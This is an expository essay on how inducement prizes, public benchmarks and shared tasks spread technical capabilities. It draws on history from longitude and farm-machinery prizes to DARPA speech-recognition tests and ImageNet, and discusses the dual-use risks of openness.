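# Inducement prizes and public benchmarks as channels for the spread of AI capabilities

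## How a contest spreads a technique, and why that can be a risk

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever reaches a stated technical goal or ranks highest on it. In 1714, for example, the British government offered one for a method of finding longitude at sea. A law signed in January 2011 gave every US federal agency broad authority to offer such prizes, which prompted the economist Williams to review what researchers know about their effects in *Innovation inducement prizes*. Private funders had also shifted toward inducement prizes. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, cites a McKinsey survey of prizes worth $100,000 or more, in which inducement prizes made up 3% of the prize money before 1991 and 78% between 1991 and 2007. The rest went to recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which reward work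 already done.

Much of the competition in computing has no prize money. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reduces it to a task, a metric and a way to authenticate the result. A leaderboard publicly ranks entries by benchmark score. A shared task is an evaluation in which many groups work on the same data and a neutral party scores them.

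In an invented contest, the Clear Speech Prize, a charity for deaf people offers £50,000 for the best software to help hearing aids pick one voice out of a noisy room. The contest opens in January 2021, with a deadline in December. The charity releases 9,000 noisy recordings from cafés and railway stations, each paired with a clean recording of the same voice, and keeps another 1,000 on its own computers. Teams send in their programs, and the charity runs them on the 1,000 recordings and posts the scores on a leaderboard.

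Those 1,000 recordings are the hidden test set, which the organiser keeps from contestants so that they cannot train on it. Without it, a program could score perfectly by storing the answers. Outside contests, researchers usually choose both the data and the measure for judging their own methods, a source of bias that Stolovitzky and colleagues call the "self-assessment trap". Even with a hidden set, if hundreds of teams enter, a few will score well by luck, so the winner's margin is weaker evidence of a better method than it seems.

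The software is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both benefit and harm. A program that recovers a voice from café noise can also recover a private conversation recorded from across the street.

### Five channels

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from those who first had it to others. A contest can cause it through five channels: published methods, proof that a task can be done, a common target for effort, shared data and code, and people trained or hired through the contest.

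A contest spreads a technique most plainly when the method is published. The charity requires the winner to publish a write-up of the program. In June 1696 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli challenged others to find the curve down which a bead slides fastest from one point to another. Five solutions came in, all correct, including an anonymous one that was probably Newton's. Jakob Bernoulli's solution was the most useful to later mathematicians because its method led to the calculus of variations. Published methods also reach readers nobody had in mind. The Oxford researcher Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* how Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out in the Soviet Union in the 1960s how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to block publication, and American engineers translated the work and used it for the US stealth bomber.

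A contest result can show that something is possible even if nobody publishes a paper on how it was done. If the top score on the Clear Speech leaderboard jumps from 60% to 90% in a week, every rival learns that 90% is possible and that money spent on reaching it would not be wasted. Some prizes exist solely to show that something can be done. The Ansari X Prize, awarded in 2004, went to the first private team to fly a craft able to carry three people to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Williams classes it as a demonstration of feasibility, some way short of a product that consumers could adopt.

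A shared target changes who works on a problem. When physicists posted a Higgs boson data problem on Kaggle, a commercial platform for data contests, none of the top ten participants was a particle physicist, and some of the new methods came from oceanography. Machine translation research has used such shared targets since 1986.

Shared data and code can still be used after a contest ends. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives the budget of L2RPN, a 2020 contest on running electricity grids with about 300 participants. Data cost €70,000, engineering €120,000, and design and scientific expertise €170,000. Prizes, travel and the conference cost about €30,000, or 8% of the total. Most of the money therefore went into things that later researchers can keep using if the organisers leave them open. In AI, sharing can spread a finished capability as well as the data and code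 used to build it, because anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

People who are trained or hired through the contest take what they know with them, so a surveillance firm could hire the runner-up even if the charity kept all its code secret. Richard and colleagues describe some companies that recruit contestants well beyond the winners, and others that sell the services of Kaggle's top-ranked "Grandmasters". In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread between AI organisations.

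### Why economists compare prizes with patents and grants

Once someone has worked out how to clean up speech, a rival can copy the idea for almost nothing. A firm that foresees this may never do the work. Patents, prizes and grants are three ways to address this problem. A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right to market the invention for a fixed period. A prize pays once a specified invention is delivered. A grant pays for work in advance, whether or not it succeeds.

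Whether a prize, a contract or a patent works best depends on what the sponsor and the inventors each know. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) was the first formal treatment of this point, according to *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002). If both sides know what an invention will cost and what it will be worth, a prize or a contract usually beats a patent, because a patent holder charges a monopoly price and some users who would have benefited go without. Economists call this lost benefit deadweight loss. Taxes to fund a prize also cause some deadweight loss, but they fall on a wide base, while the monopoly price works like a heavy tax on one small market.

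Suppose nine hearing-aid makers could use the Clear Speech method, which is free to copy and worth £10,000 to the first maker, £20,000 to the second and so on up to £90,000. A patent holder who must charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging £50,000. Five makers pay, for a total of £250,000. The other four go without the method, so the £100,000 of benefit they would have gained is lost. If the charity buys the method with its prize and publishes it, all nine makers use it and gain the full £450,000 of benefit.

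The charity had to know in advance that the method was worth having. If the makers' true valuations were a tenth of those figures, it has paid £50,000 for £45,000 of benefit. Under a patent system, a firm that knew the trade would have dropped the project and borne the cost itself. As Williams reports it, the other half of Wright's result is that prizes can lose their advantage when inventors know more than the sponsor and the sponsor must set the terms before finding out. Some sponsors protect themselves by making payment depend on use. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. The technique had not spread enough to meet that target, and Whirlpool never collected.

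The difference between patents and prizes that matters most for diffusion is in the terms of publication. A patent grants a monopoly in exchange for disclosure, so a rival can read the method but needs a licence to use it until the patent expires. A prize-giver can ask the winner both to publish the method and to let everyone use it. In 1839 the French government bought the patent on daguerreotype photography and put the technique in the public domain, and many technical improvements followed. However, this was a purchase of an existing invention rather than a prize offered in advance, and photography might have improved anyway. Better evidence comes from the life sciences, where Williams finds that property rights cut follow-on research and product development by about 30%, though she bases this on a small number of studies.

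Prize-givers do not always use this power. Some companies take the rights, in what Richard and colleagues call a "private output" model, and other sponsors leave them with the inventor. Demanding too much can also drive inventors away. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, found that when the Royal Society of Arts in London refused prizes to patented inventions, inventors with something valuable to sell mostly chose the patent. Contestants who hope to win also have a reason to keep their work secret until the contest ends. This is one argument for using grants in early-stage research, where sharing unfinished results helps everyone. Maurer and Scotchmer conclude that these mechanisms can be compared only within a particular creative environment. Rethink Priorities found no consensus in economic theory on when to prefer a prize, only rules of thumb, such as using one when the goal is clear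 but the way to reach it is unclear.

### What would have happened anyway

A contest contributes to diffusion only to the extent that a technique spreads sooner than it would have without the contest. Counting awarded prizes does not measure this. Sponsors had paid out all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes on McKinsey's list, but Williams points out that this does not show whether the inventions would have come anyway, or later, or in a worse form. Sponsors and investors both tend to pick goals that look useful and reachable. For example, several firms were already spending on faster genome sequencing when the Archon X Prize offered $10 million for it.

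Suppose the winning team for the Clear Speech Prize has a working method in October 2021 and publishes it in March 2022. Suppose also that without the prize, a university group would have found the same method a year later and published it in September 2023.

| Event | With the contest | Without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has a working method | October 2021 | October 2022 | 12 months |
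| The method is public | March 2022 | September 2023 | 18 months |
| A second maker sells a hearing aid that uses it | March 2023 | March 2024 | 12 months |

The prize sped up publication more than invention, because the charity's rules required the winner to publish quickly and the university group would have taken longer. It did less to speed up the second maker's hearing aid, because in 2022 manufacturers were still waiting for a chip fast enough to run the program. The amount of time the contest saved therefore differs at each step, and a study based only on the date of the winning entry will miss most of the effect.

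The contest may also have delayed other work. If the winning team put aside a program for wind noise in order to enter, and finished that program nine months late, the delay should be counted as a result of redirection, which means that the contest drew effort from other work rather than prompting effort that nobody would otherwise have made. Rethink Priorities guesses that large inducement prizes attract between 2 and 10 times their cash value in private money, some of which may be redirected in this way.

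Real cases are harder because nobody can observe the right-hand columns. In June 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries, an arrangement close to a prize. Kenya began its roll-out in February 2011. Poor countries had often waited 10 to 15 years for vaccines already in use in rich ones, so Williams thinks it likely that this vaccine would have arrived eventually and that the commitment brought it forward by years. Williams also cites an estimate that a similar scheme to develop a malaria vaccine would still cost less than $100 per year of healthy life, a common test of value for money, if it advanced development by one year and adoption by two.

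Histories of single prizes are a weak substitute for this kind of comparison. Sources disagree even about the outcome of the longitude prize. Stolovitzky and colleagues write that the clockmaker John Harrison won it, while Khan writes that nobody ever received it. The best-measured old prizes are those for British farm machinery, where researchers could compare patents in fields with and without a prize.

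### The worry about speed

Those 18 months benefit both deaf people and eavesdroppers. The general form of this worry comes from Bostrom, who wrote in 2017 about openness in AI as a whole. By openness he mostly meant releasing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly.

He argues first that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Safety researchers would probably publish in any case, so additional openness speeds their work less than it speeds everyone else's, and safeguards fall further behind. Second, if all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose that a safeguard takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer far ahead of the field can take that time and stay ahead, but one who is barely ahead would lose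 the lead, perhaps to somebody less careful. A safeguard that makes the system a hundred times slower raises the same problem.

The risk of misuse also grows with the number of groups that hold a technique. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% for ten groups and 63% for a hundred. Sandberg makes a related point about well-meaning groups. Some will misjudge whether a step is safe, and if any one of them can take it alone, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as the number of groups grows.

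Bostrom expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and gave more weight to how openness could tighten the race. That race is between developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and a prize for cleaner speech will not decide it. For most contests, the relevant concerns are how much time defenders have and how many people have the method.

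The first of these depends on what determines when defenders start work. Suppose firms that build secure meeting rooms need 15 months to develop a masking sound that the Clear Speech method cannot strip out. If they start when the method becomes public, conversations are exposed for 15 months with or without the contest, but the exposure begins earlier with it. If they follow their own schedule and will finish in December 2023, the contest lengthens the exposure from 3 months to 21. If the announcement of the prize in January 2021 alerts them and they start at once, they finish in April 2022, one month after publication. Earlier publication therefore does not always give defenders less warning. A contest does the most harm where defenders have a fixed schedule and do not notice the contest, and it can even help where the public target alerts them.

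### The case for openness

Using an idea doesn't use it up, so publishing a method lets all nine makers benefit at almost no cost. Bostrom accepts this, and judges the short-term and medium-term effects of faster AI progress to be substantially positive. Openness also spares researchers from repeating each other's work and makes it harder for one company or a small group to keep the gains for itself. It lets outsiders check a system and contribute to its safety, which Bostrom favours even where he doubts that everything should be released. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes much further. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him calling the benefits of openness "overwhelming" and arguing that proprietary AI systems standing between people and their information are a greater near-term danger than any catastrophe imagined from the misuse of open ones.

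Spreading a technique also helps defenders. A firm that builds secure rooms needs access to a program to test its masking sound against it. Sandberg's reasoning about many actors also works in reverse when the technique is protective. If nine funders wrongly pass over a useful safeguard, the tenth can still pay for it.

Trying to keep a technique secret may not work. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because algorithms and code are so easy to share. Sandberg finds that controls work best on technologies that need large, expensive and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, and tend to fail on those that people can develop cheaply and out of sight. Most techniques that win software contests can be developed that way. Censors may also fail to recognize what needs to be kept secret, as in the Ufimtsev affair, where they had strong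 reason to look for a military use and missed it.

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that defence keeps pace with attack. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and ruinously expensive to guard against; publishing the recipe would help attackers far more than defenders. Having many AI systems may not provide many independent protectors either, because developers who build on the same open code may all inherit the same flaw. The balance could well favour publication for a software flaw, since a repair can reach millions of machines in days, but it probably does not for a pathogen. A general verdict on openness is therefore hard to support, and it makes more sense to choose which developments to speed up.

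*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that funders and governments delay technologies that raise a risk and advance those that lower it, so that the protective ones arrive first. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, sorts the protective ones into three kinds. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing, as electronic locks do for nuclear warheads. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing the thing that causes it. Substitutes, such as solar power, do the same job with less risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), renames the approach but keeps its two conditions, which are that somebody can foresee a technology's effects and that somebody can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think that both are sometimes possible. The conditions are harder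 to meet for general-purpose methods, and much AI research is of that kind.

### Three design levers

A contest organiser chooses the target, the deadline and the rules, and so can influence timing. All three choices directly affect risk.

A contest's release conditions are set by a disclosure rule, which covers what contestants must share, with whom and when. The charity could require open code, a paper without code, or a private report to itself. It could also make teams share methods while the contest is still running, and researchers have tested the effects of that choice by experiment. Withholding can work, but it has a downside. A 1952 law lets the US government order inventors to keep a patent application secret, and Sandberg reports that such orders kept technologies out of the public domain but also reduced later invention, even after officials lifted them. A disclosure rule can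 control published methods and shared code but not what contestants remember, and a public score still shows that the task can be done.

Staged disclosure means releasing information in steps, for example first to those who can repair a flaw and later to everyone. Suppose that in March 2022 the charity gives the method only to the hearing-aid makers and the firms that build secure rooms. The room builders finish in June 2023, and the charity then publishes. Deaf customers have lost nothing, there is no exposure, and the public still gets the method three months earlier than it would have without a contest. This works only if a dozen or more companies can keep the secret for 15 months and no rival who has seen the leaderboard rebuilds the method in that time.

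A safety criterion is a contest rule that rewards, requires or forbids something in order to limit harm. The charity could accept only programs that work with a microphone worn by the listener, forbid training on private telephone calls, or offer a separate prize for a masking sound that defeats the winning entry. The separate prize would be a direct use of differential technology development, because it pays for a defence alongside the capability. Organisers have a reason to include such rules from the start. Sandberg observes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late, and that the American military resisted the locks on its own warheads for years. But every extra requirement reduces the number of entries that can qualify. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that was 99% accurate, cost under 25 cents,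 and gave results that a health worker with a primary education could read after two hours of training. Nobody ever claimed the prize, and one analyst whom Williams cites blames the number of requirements.

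## Farm machinery and useful arts: British prizes from 1750 to 1939

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held its first show at Oxford in 1839. For a century it took the show from town to town and gave prizes for ploughs, reapers, steam engines and dairy equipment. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares the records of 98 shows, covering 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, to British patents from the same years. Rethink Priorities found no other study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on patenting.

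The Society announced its list of prizes a year ahead. Non-members paid five shillings to enter a machine and got the money back if the judges found it new, even if it did not work. Engineers then tested the entries under farm conditions. They ran reapers through a real harvest, and the Society's consulting engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard horses had to pull a plough. Judges could refuse to award a prize. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal for a machine that binds cut corn into sheaves, because none of the entries worked well enough. The American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, whose first machine was among those entries, won the medal the next year with an improved one.

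From 1847 the judges worked in private and the public came in afterwards. A typical show drew about 100,000 people. The Society let inventors examine the larger manufacturers' machines, hoping that they would pick up ideas or take out licences, and it printed the judges' detailed reports in its journal. Exhibitors kept their patent rights, and after 1851 they could show an unpatented machine and apply for a patent within six months. In 1855 a group of established firms complained that the contests gave "an undue stimulus to competition".

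### Matching prizes to patents

Brunt and colleagues matched entries to patents by hand, using inventors' names and invention titles. Thomas Huckvale of Oxfordshire, for example, won a prize in 1841 for a horse-hoe that thinned turnips, and applied for a patent on horse-hoes that September. About 22% of winning entries and 17% of other entries had a patent. Patent applications peaked in the year of the show, so the researchers looked for an effect in that year. They also used title keywords to sort all British patents into farm-machinery categories, which brought in inventors who never entered a show. Between a quarter and a third of owners paid £50 to keep their patents in force beyond the third year, and the researchers counted these patents separately because many patents are worth little.

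A simple comparison of prizes and patents could still mislead. If the Society offered a prize for a steam plough because inventors were already turning to them, patents on steam ploughs would rise that year even if the prize had no effect. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society chose prize categories by a fixed rotation. It had more entries than its engineers could test, so in 1855 it set a three-year cycle: tillage and drainage, then growing and harvesting, then preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Invention in each field is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by coincidence, so a rise in patents when a category's turn came is much better evidence that the prizes caused it.

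The statistical model compares each category with itself over time. It takes the expected number of patents in a category in a given year to be

exp(*a* × log(prize money) + *b* × medals + category level + year effect + trend)

so that one extra medal multiplies the expected count by exp(*b*). For a gold medal in the rotation years *b* was 0.148, and exp(0.148) is 1.16, a rise of 16%. The same model, applied to the number of entries, gives the first two columns below. "No clear effect" means that the estimate could easily be chance.

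| Change in the prize list | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money doubled | +7% | +12% | under +1% | no clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | no clear effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% | +16% | +23% |

Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents. This is puzzling because if the Society mostly backed fashionable fields when it was free to choose, the estimates that include those years should be too high, as the researchers point out. They attribute the stronger results under rotation to the longer notice it gave inventors. Another possibility is that in other years the Society aimed its prizes at lagging fields, which would hide a real effect. It did this with harvesting machinery, where Britain trailed the United States. Luck may also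 explain part of the rotation result. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, so the gold-medal estimates for the 17 years of rotation can rest on only a few of them, and the patent model compares only ten categories.

### Why medals did more than money

The prize money was too small to pay for the work. A money prize was worth about a third of the price of one machine of the winning type, and in 1848 the Society's stewards reported that even winners did not recover their expenses. Winners also gained the right to advertise the Society's approval, and a money prize seems to have worked largely like a medal. Brunt and colleagues found that doubling the number of money prizes in a category, with their average value unchanged, raised entries by 23%, but that larger prizes attracted no more entrants than smaller ones.

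The gap between medals and money is less certain than the table suggests. The Society often offered cash and a gold medal in the same category. When the model includes both, the gold medal's effect on entries in the rotation years disappears in one version and survives in another. Its effect on patents falls to 12%. Adding a gold medal was also much rarer and more conspicuous than doubling a small cash prize.

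Better evidence on publicity comes from the Great Exhibition of 1851 at the Crystal Palace in London. Its judges picked winners from what exhibitors had already made, so the awards were not inducement prizes. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) used American patent records to compare the winning technologies with the other exhibits. After 1851, patenting rose by 40% for the winners relative to the rest, and the result held when they allowed for earlier trends in each technology and for patent quality. A comparison with technologies described on the front page of the magazine *Scientific American* led them to suggest that awards encourage later invention partly by publicising promising fields. The judges may have favoured fields that were about to grow anyway, which earlier trends would not reveal, so the farm prizes under rotation remain the cleaner test of cause.

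### Redirection and delay

Brunt and colleagues conclude that redirection, such as a move from threshing machines to ploughs, cannot explain the boost they observed (abstract of their published article, reproduced in the blog post *Economics of Innovation*, 2012). In one test, they followed individual inventors. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those changed category. If prizes had drawn inventors away from other work, they should have tended to move into a category when it had prizes on offer, but Brunt and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Because so few people switched, however, the test could have missed a moderate tendency.

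Stronger evidence comes from inventors who patented farm machinery but never entered the contests. A gold medal raised renewed patents by 36% among this group, compared with 23% among all inventors, and the group also showed no clear tendency to switch towards prize categories. Brunt and colleagues suggest that these inventors used the prize list as a guide to where the opportunities were. If so, the Society's choice of target influenced many inventors who never competed for its medals.

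Inventors could also have timed their patent applications to the shows. Suppose a category normally produces 100 patents a year, and in each of the two years without a prize inventors hold back five applications until the show. The counts become 95, 95 and 110, which puts the show year 16% above the others even though there are no extra inventions. That matches the estimated effect of a gold medal on the count of all patents. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude this. They also cannot tell how many inventors applied for a patent only because the crowds at a show made copying more likely. The result for non-entrants makes delay a less likely explanation, because someone who is not exhibiting has little reason to wait for the show. The true effect could also be larger than estimated, because the study does not count inventions that nobody patented or patents that came in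 later years.

Rotation could also delay the spread of improvements. In 1868 a writer in the Society's journal complained that the Society might wait two years to tell the public about an improvement because the machine's year of trial had not come round.

### Prizes that ruled out patents

The Royal Society of Arts, which began giving prizes in London in 1754, required winners to give up any claim to a patent and let anybody make the invention. In Khan's random sample of about 2,500 of its awards up to 1850, only 15% went to the kinds of things that could be patented. Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered nearly 6,000 prizes and paid out about a third of them. More than half of the money went to the "polite arts", mainly painting, drawing and sculpture, and only 16% to manufacturing and mechanics. Most of the famous inventors of the industrial revolution never won a prize from the Society.

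They had good financial reasons to stay away. The average cash prize in the nineteenth century was £16, while an English patent could cost £120 with expenses by the middle of that century, according to Brunt and colleagues. An inventor who expected to earn £50 from a patent was better off taking the prize, but one who expected £1,000 was better off paying for the patent. Prizes therefore tended to attract inventors who expected to earn less from a patent, a pattern economists call adverse selection. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, turned down 20 guineas for his improved window shutters so that he could patent them. Inventors could also keep their methods secret. In 1760 several people applied for a prize for catching rats, but none of them explained their method well enough to win. A supporter of the Society of Arts admitted that the sum was too small to make a man give away the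 secret that earned him his living.

Some winners tried to have both a prize and a patent. The Society of Arts gave Adam Scott of Guildford 30 guineas for a plough on condition that it sell for two and a half guineas. The Society then found that Scott was selling the plough at four times that price under a patent in another person's name. In 1798 it issued a public warning, barred Scott from future awards and invited anyone interested to copy the specification at its offices.

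Khan also counted the patents taken out by 1890 in the field of each award, and found fewer in fields where the Society of Arts gave gold and silver medals. Khan attributes this mainly to adverse selection, but allows that there could be other reasons. It is good evidence that the prizes missed the fields where patenting was growing, but it does not show that they slowed any field down. The Society itself came to regard the policy as a failure. By 1851 it was lobbying for a better patent system, and one of its later secretaries, Henry Trueman Wood, called its efforts "quite futile".

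### Where the two histories disagree

Khan objects to the farm-machinery study because exhibitors could hold both a prize and a patent for the same machine, so they never had to choose. This is correct, and it largely reconciles the two sets of findings. The farm shows are evidence that a prize can add something to a patent system, while the Society of Arts provides evidence that a small prize is a poor replacement for a patent when inventors can have only one.

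The two bodies may also have differed in how well they judged. Members of the Society of Arts accused its committees of favouritism, whereas the Agricultural Society tested machines in fields. Khan (2021), in *Going for Gold*, found a similar weakness at industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874, where prize winners tended to be wealthier than patentees and awards were unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Of the inventions on a standard list of important advances in farm machinery, 63% were entered at the Agricultural Society's shows. This shows that good inventors took part, but it does not prove that the judges picked the right ones.

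Neither history measures diffusion directly. Patent counts measure new inventions, and nobody has counted the farms that bought a winning plough or the workshops that copied one. The evidence that the shows spread techniques is attendance figures, the printed reports and testimony from people in the trade, such as the implement maker J. A. Ransome, who said that the prizes let makers in every district learn from the best examples. The Society of Arts may have done better at spreading techniques than its patent record suggests. A free design for a small farm tool could spread widely without appearing in patent records, and Khan accepts that the Society helped such tools to spread. She also cites Lim's study of English farming prizes from 1754 to 1870, which found that they had a modest effect on technical progress but were a significant channel for information.

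Software differs from ploughs most in how easily it can be copied. Anyone who has the code of a winning program can run it at once, while a visitor who admired a winning plough still needed a foundry to make one. Visitors could, however, learn much of a plough's design by looking at it, whereas a leaderboard score reveals nothing about how a program works. The disclosure rule therefore matters much more in a software contest than it did at the farm shows.

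AI contests resemble the farm shows less closely in how winners profit. A medal was valuable because it helped to sell machines, often with a patent to keep imitators away. A firm that must publish its code to collect a prize can no longer charge much for copies, so it has to earn its return from services, hiring or reputation. A contest with that rule is closer to the Society of Arts' prizes than to the farm shows, and the teams with the most valuable methods are the most likely to stay away. Their absence matters less for diffusion if another team can do nearly as well, because everyone can use the code that team publishes.

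## Shared tests in speech and image recognition

In the mid-1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research of potential use to the American military, began requiring the speech recognition groups it funded to test their programs on the same recordings, accept the same measure of success and explain their methods to one another. Researchers call this the common task method. DARPA had the money and authority to make it the norm throughout AI research, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The method also avoided the problem that had troubled the Society of Arts, because DARPA was already paying the groups for their work and they lost little income by giving their methods away.

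### Why DARPA wanted a score

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech research to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication counts, Koch and Peterson (2024) conclude that Pierce's criticism largely shut off funding for computational linguistics between 1970 and 1986, apart from one attempt at speech recognition in the early 1970s.

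DARPA also had trouble judging the AI research it funded. A history the agency commissioned found that its managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to evaluate it. Grantees kept a "code of silence" about each other's failures, so during talks a manager would look for signs of nerves in the speaker and confusion in the audience. Meanwhile, the market for expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by specialists, was heading for collapse.

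According to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in 1985. Groups would build programs to transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and everybody, including the losers, would have to share their methods. They say Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first one in 1987. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne with the emphasis on evaluation and argues that no other kind of speech and language programme could have won American funding at the time, because Pierce had accused the field of living on glamour and deceit. The linguist Mark Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one colleague found the tests "like being in first grade again", but the groups went along with them because money was so scarce.

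### The first test, March 1987

The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, was the neutral party. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out its rules. Two groups took part, one at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and one at BBN, an engineering firm in Massachusetts. BBN wrote 2,200 sentences of the kind a naval officer might put to a computer, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The Bureau gave both groups a large share of the recordings for building their programs. It held back the rest, and in the last week of February it sent the groups 100 test sentences to transcribe before a DARPA meeting in March.

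The rules barred the groups from tuning their programs on the test sentences. As a further check, three people visited both sites and each read 30 sentences into a microphone. The programs were so slow that they processed only three to five sentences in a half-hour session.

This first test was not fully neutral. Each group could use its own scoring software, and the Bureau did not supply a standard program until the next round, in October. Both groups also had the complete list of 2,200 sentences. Pallett notes that some of their grammars, which limit the word sequences a program will consider, fitted that list, including the test sentences.

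The groups then met to report their results and explain their systems. Further tests followed in October 1987, June 1988, and February and October 1989. A group that heard about a better method at one meeting could report results from its own version at the next, seven or eight months later.

The main measure was the word error rate. A scorer lines up the program's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the program got wrong (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

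word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a speaker says the ten words "how many ships left port before noon on the ninth", and the program writes "how many chips left the port before noon on ninth". It has replaced "ships" with "chips", added a "the" before "port" and dropped the "the" before "ninth". The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "ships" would. Researchers knew that this measure was crude, but they didn't have to argue about the score it produced.

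### How statistical methods spread

BBN entered a hidden Markov model. This type of program treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word, each of which produces a range of audible signals with different probabilities. The program learns these probabilities from recordings, then transcribes a new recording by searching for the sequence of words most likely to have produced it. CMU entered a program based on hand-written rules. According to Koch and Peterson, BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the hidden Markov model won decisively.

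The 1987 result was weak evidence for statistical methods, though Koch and Peterson treat it as a revelation. One version of the test contained 836 words. If a program gets one word in ten wrong, chance alone will typically move its score on a test of that size by about one percentage point. Groups could also choose between a test with unfamiliar speakers and an easier one with speakers whose voices the program had trained on, and BBN's program was the kind that trained on its speakers' voices. If CMU took the harder test, the two scores did not measure the same thing. The stronger evidence for statistical methods comes from 1988 and later.

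Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", in the words of John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries. Raj Reddy, who led the CMU team, co-wrote a retrospective, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. His group had built one of the first such systems, Dragon, in the 1970s. In 1987 CMU produced Sphinx, a hidden Markov system that could recognize speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on, and its successor had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. CMU had lost the first test with a rule-based system, but Sphinx dates from the same year as that test, so the group may have begun to switch to statistical methods before it saw the result.

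Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, reported that error rates had fallen more than fivefold over the previous decade. Scores are hard to compare over time because DARPA's managers moved on to a harder task whenever one became manageable. From about 1992 the groups' systems transcribed people reading newspaper text aloud, and from 1995 they transcribed real broadcasts, with music, background noise and unscripted talk. The broadcast figures come from NIST's account, *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, and from Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*.

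| Year | Material | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 (pilot) | A business news programme on public radio | 27% |
| 1997 | Radio and television news | 16.2% |
| 1998 | Radio and television news | 13.5% |

The 1998 results are also the clearest sign of how far the ability had spread. IBM had the lowest error rate, but NIST found no statistically significant difference between its system and those of Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French national laboratory. In 1987 the only entrants had been two American groups under contract to DARPA. By 1998 the programme, which the American military had funded, had competitors of similar skill in at least three countries.

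Reddy and his colleagues attribute most of the progress to statistical learning, supported by more computing power and more data, so the scores were probably not the main cause. They call the shared collections of recordings critical. NIST and the Linguistic Data Consortium distributed these worldwide, and anyone could train on them without entering a test. The need for a common test gave DARPA a reason to make the recordings, though a funder could in principle have paid for them without holding a contest. The meetings also gave rival groups a reason to look closely at the systems that had just beaten them.

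### ImageNet and the 2012 result

Shared tests soon spread to other parts of AI, and to fields such as protein-structure prediction. Many of them dropped the neutral scorer, and researchers put the test data on the internet, where anyone could tune a program to it. A Max Planck Institute page, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, says such benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

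ImageNet, a collection of photographs with labels for the objects in them, was stricter. Its creators ran an annual contest from 2010 to 2017 and kept the answers to the test images to themselves. Contestants had about 1.3 million labelled images to learn from, far more than any academic group had assembled before. The creators had hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images. A program had to sort each test image into one of 1,000 categories and could make five guesses. Its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

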